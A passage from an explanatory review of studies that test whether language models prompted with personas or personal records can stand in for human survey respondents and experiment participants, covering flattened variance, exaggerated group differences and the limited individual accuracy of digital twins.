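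Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers to the same prompt look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of their similarity. The original study collected no human answers, so it can't show whether 25 people would have written more varied metaphors.

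## Simulated survey panels compared with real surveys

Answers from a panel of persona prompts should vary between personas and also within each persona, because real people who fit the same description differ from each other. If *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* is right that a persona prompt brings out what "one" says in a group, a model's answers will vary between personas but hardly at all within each one. Early comparisons with real surveys mainly covered averages and simple relationships, while newer ones measure the two kinds of variation separately.

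### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to make the original case for simulated panels. For each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, they had the model complete a sentence about how that person had voted. Mitt Romney received 39 percent of the simulated vote in 2012, compared with 40 percent among the real respondents. Donald Trump received 43 percent of the simulated vote in 2016, compared with 48 percent among the real respondents, and 47 percent in 2020, compared with 41 percent. The 2020 comparison is the fairest test because GPT-3's training text ended before that election.

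In another test, GPT-3 filled in one survey answer at a time from the rest of a real person's answers, and the associations between pairs of variables were about as strong as in the real data. This gives limited support to the view that a language model can stand in for a group of individuals. The prompt already contained the person's other answers, so the model had to continue a consistent set of opinions rather than invent one.

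Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained assistant. They gave it personas with demographic and political traits and had it rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to those in the election studies, but the individual ratings varied less than people's did. When the researchers estimated how each trait was related to the ratings, 48 percent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real answers, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. Small changes in wording also changed the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

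Both models are now obsolete. The contrast between them is only weak evidence for the theory that post-training narrows a model's answers, because the two studies used different questions and gave the models different information about each person.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, distinguished two errors in simulating groups, either of which can occur without the other. A model misportrays a group if its answers are closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members do say, which makes the group's average wrong. It flattens a group if it makes the members too alike, which makes the spread of answers too small.

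To distinguish misportrayal from flattening, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Comparing these answers with those of four models revealed both errors. The researchers argue that misportrayal occurs because online text rarely identifies its author's background, so what a model has learned about a named group often comes from other people's writing about it. Flattening follows from a training method that rewards likely answers. Changes to the prompts and sampling settings reduced both errors but didn't remove them.

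### One typical person per group

Suppose half of a population belongs to group A, where 60 percent answer yes to a question, and half to group B, where 40 percent do. The variance of all the answers has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

The table compares the real population with four panels that might stand in for it.

| Panel | Yes in A | Yes in B | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
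|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| One undecided person, whatever the persona | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One decided person, whatever the persona | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One typical person per group, who always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A milder version of one person per group | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

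Nearly all the disagreement among the real people is between members of the same group, while in the panel simulated with one typical person per group, all of it is between groups. Both panels have 50 percent yes overall and a total variance of 0.25, so a researcher who checked only the average and the spread would miss this difference.

The error appears when the researcher compares the groups, which are 20 percentage points apart in reality but 80 points apart in the last row. With 100 respondents in each group, the standard error of that difference would also fall from about 7 points to about 4, because respondents within a group vary less. The exaggerated difference would therefore look more certain than the real one.

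On a rating scale, a typical person can give an answer in the middle. If two groups average 6 and 5, simulated respondents who always give their group's average keep the one-point difference and lose only the variation within groups. So when a panel exaggerates differences between groups on a rating scale, the model must be wrong about what is typical of each group, as well as producing too little variety.

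### How much a persona determines

The Pew Research Center tested simulated panels on American public opinion. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), the model received a real panel member's profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) answers its title question "Not Really" and reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Simulating each group as one typical person would produce both errors.

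Suchecki and Florès measured both errors on one scale. In the main part of their study, they built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the respondent's country, nine facts about their life (such as age, education and health) and their ratings of 21 personal values (such as following rules or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, with a new conversation for every question.

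The researchers used the same 31 facts to predict people's answers and each model's answers, and tested the predictions on respondents they had not used for fitting. The variance that the facts predict is like the variance between groups in the earlier example, except that each group is now a set of people with similar profiles. The remaining variance corresponds to the variance within groups. The table gives Suchecki and Florès' averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the variance of people's answers to each question is 1.

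| Respondents | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variance of Gemini's answers is fairly realistic, but the 31 facts explain about 70 percent of it, compared with only about a fifth of the variance among real people. The variance between Gemini's personas is more than three times what it should be, and the variance among simulated people with the same profile is less than a third of the realistic level.

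A model that always gave the true average answer for each profile would score about 0.19 in the first column and zero in the second. Both models score far higher than 0.19 in the first column, so they exaggerate how much a profile matters as well as leaving out the variety among similar people. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance explained by the persona was 1.22 for each model, more than the total variance of people's answers and over five times the variance the persona explains for people.

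The models' answers are closer to what is typical of a profile than an individual's answers are. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answers of people with each profile. Gemini's answers correlated with these averages at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the specific person each persona was based on. Each persona's answers resemble those of one fairly consistent person, but often not the person typical of that profile, whose answers would correlate with the average at 1.

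Noise alone does not seem to explain why people's answers are harder to predict than GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès recalculated the results for different amounts of noise. If noise made up 40 percent of the variance in people's answers, the 31 facts would explain about 32 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. That amount of noise is realistic, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that about 61 percent of the variance in its survey answers was stable. Noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance to close the gap on a typical question.

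The objection about temperature is stronger for Gemini, because the researchers ran it at 0, which removes nearly all random variation between runs and so lowers the unexplained variance. But GPT-5-mini had even less unexplained variance at its fixed setting of 1.

### Answers that hardly anyone gives

The exception to this pattern is a question about interest in politics, where the persona explained less variance in the models' answers than in people's because the models gave almost every persona the same answer. Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80 percent of the personas, and GPT-5-mini chose it even more often. Only 33 percent of people gave that answer. About one simulated person in 1,000 was not at all interested in politics, compared with one real person in five.

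This resembles one typical person for the whole population more than it resembles one for each group, except that most real people gave a different answer. Across all 15 questions, the most common answer made up about 46 percent of each model's responses and 30 percent of people's. The American polling firm Verasight found a similar gap in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, where a quarter of people but none of the simulated respondents chose "daily" on one question.

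The averages were often wrong too. On a typical question in the European study, each model's average differed from people's by about half a standard deviation. Suchecki and Florès found that both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. The simulated Europeans were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change, less religious and less in favor of teaching children obedience than real Europeans. But on whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers showed too little trust and GPT-5-mini's too much. A researcher using only one of the models could not have known which error to expect.

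Election forecasts also depend mainly on getting averages right. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 percentage points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polls. The gap is fairly small. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out.

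### Which facts the models overuse

Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the three kinds of facts in each persona.

| Kind of fact | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Demographics and life situation | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

For GPT-5-mini, nearly all of the excess comes from personal values. Its answers depend only slightly too much on demographic facts and slightly too little on country. A researcher might therefore find realistic differences between simulated men and women, or Poles and Spaniards, even though the panel greatly exaggerates the differences between traditional and untraditional people. Gemini's answers depend too much on both personal values and demographic facts.

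Both models rely heavily on facts in the persona that sound like the question. People's answers about how responsible they feel for reducing climate change depend most on the country they live in. The importance they place on caring for nature accounts for 25 percent of what the persona can explain in their answers, compared with 62 percent in GPT-5-mini's. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance placed on equal treatment accounts for 14 percent for people and 67 percent for GPT-5-mini. People who say that equality matters to them often have other reasons to oppose redistribution, but the model's answers for them mostly support it.

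The prompt may have encouraged this. The values always came last, right before the question, and the researchers didn't try another order. They also shortened the survey's description of each value to a brief label. Country might have affected the models' answers more if it had been next to the question, or if the questions had named the country instead of referring to "your country".

### Describing people in less detail

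If a model contains a varied population, a vaguer description should produce more variety. Kang and colleagues expect this of base models. Suchecki and Florès ran an experiment with GPT-5-mini that can test this, although they designed it to find out how the model uses the facts in a persona. For each question, they removed the three facts that had explained most of the model's answers and asked 1,000 personas again. In another version, they kept the three labels but replaced each value with "not recorded".

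The first and last columns of the table come from Suchecki and Florès, and the middle column is the difference between them.

| Persona | Explained by the facts shown | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 facts | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three facts removed | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
| Three facts "not recorded" | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.420 |

If a pollster surveying real people loses the record of everyone's income, the variance that income explained becomes unexplained, but the total variance in their answers stays the same. In GPT-5-mini's answers, removing three facts lowered the explained variance by 0.197 and raised the unexplained variance by only 0.012, so the total fell by 0.185.

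This is strong evidence against the group reading for this model. When the prompt omits a person's attitude to nature, GPT-5-mini bases its answer on the remaining 28 facts, rather than answering as a nature lover in one run and an indifferent person in the next. Those 28 facts explained more of the variance when the prompt included only them (0.230) than when it included all 31 (0.184).

Adding facts to each persona would therefore make a panel more varied, but mostly in ways that follow from those facts. The added differences would be realistic only if the model gave each fact the right weight.

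### Opinions that go together too well

Each question in the European study had its own conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Any correlation between two questions therefore had to come from the persona. The simulated correlations were stronger than those among real people, even though real people's correlations also come from everything the persona leaves out.

Suchecki and Florès used a measure called the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns there are in a set of answers. It is calculated from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between the questions:

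PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio equals 15 if the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if all the answers rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Because Σλ is always 15 here and Σλ² equals the sum of all the squared correlations in the table, the ratio also gives the size of a typical correlation between two questions, which is about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

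The models' overuse of personal values would explain this. If valuing equal treatment strongly affects answers about income, immigration and fairness, those answers will correlate more strongly than they do among real people. In the simulated panel, someone's view on immigration therefore predicts their view on taxes better than it would in reality.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 US General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One measure was the share of variance that a single underlying dimension could explain. Barrie and Cerina concluded that the simulated belief systems are distorted.

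When simulated answers are too strongly correlated, the panel also leaves out some kinds of people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from that of the most similar simulated respondent, using data from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. All six models tested left some real people without a close match. Under the study's main settings, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the survey percentages. Because that program ignores correlations between questions, it produces many implausible people, but it also produces some unusual people who resemble real respondents.

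### A questionnaire audit

Psychologists usually combine several questions into a scale that measures, for example, work engagement, and they have standard tests of whether such a scale works. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied these tests to 37 language models. For human data, they used the answers of 263 employees in Lithuania to 68 questions about organizational change, work engagement and job performance. Lithuanian is useful for testing models because they have learned from far less Lithuanian text than English text.

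The models answered as the real employees, and the researchers combined six kinds of comparison into one score. The best model scored 0.81, a Gaussian copula scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The copula is a statistical method, with no language model, that copies the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, then draws random respondents. The researchers fitted it to other employees, so it had no information about the 100 people. On these measures, the best language model added nothing to what a conventional method could learn from a small survey. Unlike a language model, though, the copula needs a real survey to start from.

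A simple classifier could also tell the synthetic respondents from the real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 for the median model. Given one real questionnaire and one synthetic one, it would identify the synthetic one 99 times out of 100. A classifier may succeed by detecting a trivial habit, so this figure doesn't show how serious the differences are. One visible difference was that synthetic respondents used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across the questions was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people.

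Other results have clearer consequences for research:

- The researchers trained a statistical model on synthetic answers and used it to predict the answers of real employees. Its average R² was −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. A model trained on real answers reached 0.28.
- They tested seven indirect effects, in which one variable influences another through a third, that had not appeared in the human data. In the synthetic data, four of the seven were statistically significant.
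- They compared which questions on the work engagement scale go together. For 10 of the 37 models, the match with people was no better than they could get by shuffling the questions.

The human sample was small, so it may have missed some real indirect effects. But the same over-strong correlations would also create false ones, and they can make a simulated questionnaire look better than the real one. Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, which for k questions with an average correlation r is

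α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For six questions with an average correlation of 0.2, α is 0.60, which most researchers would consider poor. If a model doubles the correlation to 0.4, α rises to 0.80, which they would consider good. Someone who tried out a new questionnaire on simulated people might therefore keep questions that don't work. A high α in this case does not show whether a respondent would give the same answers again.

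Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried telling the models to avoid bias and showing them examples of real people's answers. Neither closed the gap.

### Results that do not fit the pattern

The same audit found realistic differences between groups. The researchers changed one fact in a persona, such as whether the employee was a manager, and measured how far the answers moved. Changing the job role moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. For education, the shift was 0.33 and the real difference was 0.44. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06.

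This contradicts the idea that personas always exaggerate differences between groups, although with only 263 people the real differences are themselves uncertain. It is closer to the European results for GPT-5-mini, where demographic facts had only slightly too much influence. Even when the difference between groups is realistic, Cohen's d can be inflated because the synthetic answers vary less than real ones.

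In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the model pulled the answers of party groups toward an even split instead of exaggerating their differences. The errors for these groups were between 10.4 and 13.8 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. This pattern is closer to the undecided person in the earlier table, whose answers hardly depend on the persona. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the question and the facts in the prompt, so a correction that works for one panel could make another worse.

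Personas can also add real information about groups. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by C. Wang (2026) that used the same European survey. When the prompt didn't mention the country, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Naming the country raised it to 0.52.

Some of the best results come from market research. Maier and colleagues (2025) had models describe in free text how likely they were to buy a product. A program then compared each reply with a reference statement for every point on the rating scale and converted the reply into a distribution over those points. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, this method ranked the products about 90 percent as reliably as repeating the human survey would. It also produced realistic distributions of answers, which is rare. Part of the spread in answers may come from the conversion,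 since a single vague reply counts partly toward several points on the scale. The method can therefore produce a realistic distribution without simulating people who disagree.

González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) compared simulated answers with a Chilean survey based on a random sample, and found an accuracy above 0.90 on questions about trust. The significance of this result depends on how much the real respondents disagreed. If 90 percent of people give the same answer to a question, a model that gives this typical answer for everyone would also be right 90 percent of the time.

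## Predicting particular people

The strictest test of whether a language model can simulate a group of individuals uses digital twins, each of which stands for a real, identified person. A model that can simulate individuals should predict how a particular person differs from the average.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

Suppose 100 people answer a question, and 80 say yes and 20 say no. A program that uses no information about individuals and always predicts yes is right 80 times. Another program predicts no for 20 people, ten of whom said no. It is right for those ten and for 70 of the 80 people who said yes, so it also scores 80, even though it can partly distinguish the people who said no from those who said yes.

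People also change their answers. Suppose the researchers repeat the question a few weeks later, and six people switch from yes to no and six from no to yes. The first answers then correctly predict the second for 88 of the 100 people.

| Prediction | Correct | Compared with people's own consistency | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 80% | 91% | 0 |
| No for 20 people, half of them correctly | 80% | 91% | 0.38 |
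| The person's own earlier answer | 88% | 100% | 0.63 |

A program that ignores the individual can thus be "91 percent as accurate as people are about themselves". The correlation between predictions and answers distinguishes it from a program that predicts how people differ. This correlation is undefined when the prediction never varies, but researchers usually count it as zero.

The retest also sets a ceiling on how well a single answer can be predicted. Each answer has a stable part and a momentary part, and the correlation r between a person's two answers equals the stable share of the variance. A predictor without information about people's momentary states can explain at most r of the variance in a single answer, or 63 percent here, and only if it predicts everyone's stable part exactly. The person's own earlier answer explains only r², or 39 percent, because it has momentary variation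 too. An excellent model could therefore predict people's answers better than their earlier answers do.

### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults using a two-hour interview with each. An AI system conducted the interviews by voice, asking about people's life stories and their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and five economic games with real money, then did all of it again two weeks later.

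An early version of the study reported that the twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85 percent of the participants' own consistency. Knowing the common answer raises a twin's score on this measure, as the example shows. A revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, also gives the accuracy of choosing the most common answer for everyone, so readers can calculate how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency each kind of twin closes.

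| Prediction | Correct | Compared with people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin built from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin built from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

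Predictions based on demographic facts such as age, race and party are hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview closes half of the gap, which is good evidence that twins based on interviews capture something about individuals. Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins matched this generic simulation 75 percent of the time and the real person 61 percent of the time. Twins with both an interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and the real person 73 percent of the time.

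Part of the gain comes from looking up answers in the interview. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with it, but participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions. For about four in ten, they had said something from which the answer could be inferred. Someone who mentions studying full time, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

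The interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins with an interview and survey answers, 0.28 for a prediction that everyone makes the average choice, and 0.21 for a prediction that participants repeat their own earlier choices. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to choose whatever earns the most money, which participants' descriptions of themselves did not reduce. Several of the researchers have since founded or acquired shares in companies that simulate people, though they collected the data before those companies existed.

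### The same twins in new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and answered the questions from the new studies.

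The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each of 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
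|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers have an accuracy of 0.63, so 0.75 is 0.12 better than chance. The full record adds only 0.014 to the accuracy of a model given no information about the person. It improves the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variance. The correlation in the second row is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.

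An example from Peng and colleagues shows how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel they lack control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

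The twins' answers were also closer to each other than to those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the person's, by 0.175 from that of a model with no information, and by 0.132 from a demographic twin's. Some of the difference from the person is unavoidable, because people's answers vary from moment to moment in ways no twin can predict. But the twins' answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

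Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

Testing the twins on published experiments may make them look more accurate than they are. In a well-known test of the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, the twins showed the effect strongly, but they did not show it in a newly designed test. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the well-known result from its training text.

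### Subtracting the average answer

Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, had earlier judged the same twins a success, with 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved in repeating their own answers on a retest. *Item-Mean Surrogates* explains the disagreement by reconstructing that evaluation. The twins reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy, but a program that predicted the average answer of the other participants reached 92.6 percent.

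They repeated the comparison on three more datasets. One comes from Peng and colleagues' new studies. Another contains GPT-3's predictions for the American National Election Studies, from Argyle and colleagues' work on silicon samples. The last, SocSci210, covers 210 social science studies. They tested a model on 40 of those studies after other researchers had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the other 170.

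To measure what the models knew about individuals, they subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the prediction:

R² = [correlation of (xₚᵢ − mᵢ) with (x̂ₚᵢ − mᵢ)]²

Here xₚᵢ is person p's answer to question i, x̂ₚᵢ is the prediction, and mᵢ is the average answer to that question. A model that always predicts mᵢ gets no credit.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained (R²) |
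|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, 40 unseen studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. The accuracy scores use different definitions, so they are comparable only within a row.

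People in Twin-2K-500 answered twice, and the retest ceiling is 61 percent, so the twins explained less than a tenth of what a perfect predictor could. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusion with figures of 3 percent for Peng and colleagues' studies and 54 percent for the ceiling.

Chance alone doesn't explain the small share. In the earlier version, the researchers randomly reassigned the personas to other participants 10,000 times. The highest R² from these mismatched pairs was 0.03 percent, compared with 3.05 percent for the correct pairs. The twins therefore contain a very small amount of real information about their humans.

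Most of the missing information concerns people's lasting opinions on particular questions. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about 10 percent of this component, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model had not seen, recovered 58 percent. The model did far better on ten questions about policy than on the others, which suggests a record helps mainly with questions close to what it covers.

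This could mean that the records lack the necessary information or that the model fails to use it. A conventional regression on the same records helps separate these explanations. It explained 15.4 percent of the individual variation in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0 percent in the new studies, two to three times as much as the language model. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers which facts matter for each question, but its success shows that the records contain information the language model did not use. The regression still left three-quarters of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500 unexplained.

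The predictions also varied too little from person to person. In the earlier version of *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the standard deviation of the model's answers to a typical question was 65 percent of the human figure in Peng and colleagues' studies, 57 percent in Twin-2K-500 and 50 percent in SocSci210. Panels of simulated personas show a similarly narrow spread, although the models predicting particular people had much more detailed information about each person.

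### When the record is close to the question

The most favorable results come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Kinzinger and Hartmann wanted to know whether companies could build twins from customer data they already hold, instead of running special interviews. They gave three openly available models up to 766 facts about each of 500 people and asked the models 183 other questions from the same survey.

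The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen 3, when it received the facts as a list of questions and answers and replied without reasoning.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| All facts | 0.762 | 0.504 |

With reasoning, the correlation rose to 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' study. The twins' answers also varied about as much as people's did. Averaged over all the setups, their standard deviation was 88 to 107 percent of the human figure, depending on the model. Extra facts helped most with questions the model had got wrong without any information. Accuracy on these questions rose by 8.6 percentage points between the demographic prompt and the full one, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest questions.

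Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey captures more of what distinguishes people than the personality and ability tests in Twin-2K-500 do. The topics of the test questions are consistent with this. About two-thirds concern migration, housing, work or income, and only about 4 percent concern attitudes, values or personality. Facts about someone's life constrain one another much more than opinions do. For example, a retired person has no working hours, and someone born in Germany has no year of arrival. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions but otherwise divided the survey at random, so the prompt could easily include a question closely related to a test question.

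The gain in accuracy also needs a better baseline. It was measured against the model's prediction without any information about the person, which isn't always the most common answer among Germans. Some of the gain could therefore come from better estimates of which answers are common in this sample. That would not explain the high correlations, which are strong evidence that the twins can distinguish people on questions of this kind.

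In psychology experiments, by contrast, a participant's background often has little to do with the task. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested personas on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from such experiments. Before each transcript, they added a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers on record. They then measured the probability a model gave to the participant's actual choices.

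The added information made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (a very slight worsening) to d = 0.02 depending on the model. Base models did not do meaningfully better than assistants, and the result was the same in developmental experiments, where behavior is known to vary with age. One reason may be that the transcripts contain each participant's earlier choices in the session, which could already reveal much of what age or education would. The test therefore shows that a brief description adds little to a record of behavior, not that individual differences are impossible to predict.

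### Training on other people's answers

The regression in *Item-Mean Surrogates* did well because it could learn how one answer relates to another. Language models can learn this too if researchers fine-tune them on data in which the same people answer many questions.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on the others. It reached 75.2 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, closing 79 percent of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 69.0 percent. Training with only demographic facts reached 62.2 percent, so most of the success depended on the detailed records. But the fine-tuned model had seen other people's answers to the same test questions. A conventional statistical method that had also seen such answers,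 and used survey answers but no interviews, reached 72.6 percent.

Fine-tuning works less well on new questions. One version of the SocSci210 model explained 7.6 percent of the individual variation in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7 percent in unseen studies. The other version, shown in the table above, explained 3.7 and 1.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, also explained 1.8 percent in the unseen studies, so neither version had learned anything about individuals that carried over to new studies.

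Fine-tuning can make a model look more like a group while making it worse at predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers from Twin-2K-500. In their new studies, the spread of the fine-tuned model's answers was closer to the human spread than the original model's was. But the fine-tuned model recovered less of people's lasting opinions on particular questions, and most of the variation it added did not match the actual differences between people.

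Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, trained a model based on Qwen3-8B to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model also received descriptions of both tasks. The researchers recruited about 600 people and assigned each of them six of 12 decision tasks. Some tasks involved learning which option pays best, and others involved weighing risks, judging categories or quantities, or sharing money.

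To check whether the model used the information about the person, the researchers replaced the first set of choices with another participant's or removed it. The table shows the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices of people it had not trained on, converted from the study's log-likelihood scores.

| Target task | Same person's choices | Another person's choices | No earlier task |
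|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Weighing risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Judging categories and quantities | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Sharing and cooperating | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

The model predicted best on every kind of task when it was given the correct person's choices. A better general understanding of the tasks can't explain the difference, since the other conditions use the same model. The gains over using another person's choices are small, from 0.2 to 3 percentage points. They are in addition to what the model could learn from the participant's earlier choices within the target task, which it was given in all three conditions.

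This is direct evidence that a language model can learn something about an individual from behavior in one setting and use it in another. The extent of this ability is less clear. When Asano and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training, the model still did better than one without cross-task training on nine of the 12, but mostly by very little. They did not swap participants in that test, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions of people in general. In a task where people had to learn which of two options paid more, the model captured the overall tendency in participants' losses from poor choices, but its predicted losses varied less from person to person than the real ones.

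## Model size, newer models and assistant training

Findings about one language model may not hold for a larger or newer one. Models differ in size, generation and post-training, and these differences are easy to confuse. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns during training. A generation is a developer's release, such as Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, and a new one usually brings different training text and methods. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Comparing an old, small base model with a new, large assistant changes all three at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare different sizes within one generation, similar sizes from different generations, or an assistant with its own base model.

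### Simulated participants who know too much

Aher and colleagues simulated four classic experiments with a series of OpenAI models, each more expensive and supposedly more capable than the last. In three of the experiments, the results became more realistic along the series. In the ultimatum game, the smallest model's simulated people accepted small and large offers about equally often. With the largest of the five models in this test, they nearly always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted a tenth or less, as real people do. Only that model reproduced people's trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", which are grammatical but easy to misread. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, where participants are ordered to give someone electric shocks, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants.

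The simulated people in the ultimatum game also differed consistently from one another. If a $2 offer was likely to be accepted for a given pair of names, a $3 offer usually was too, with correlations above 0.9 among offers from $1 to $4. Titles seem to explain much of the difference between pairs. A "Mr." accepted $2 from a "Ms." about 60 percent of the time, while a "Ms." accepted $2 from a "Mr." about 20 percent of the time. Human studies don't consistently find such a difference.

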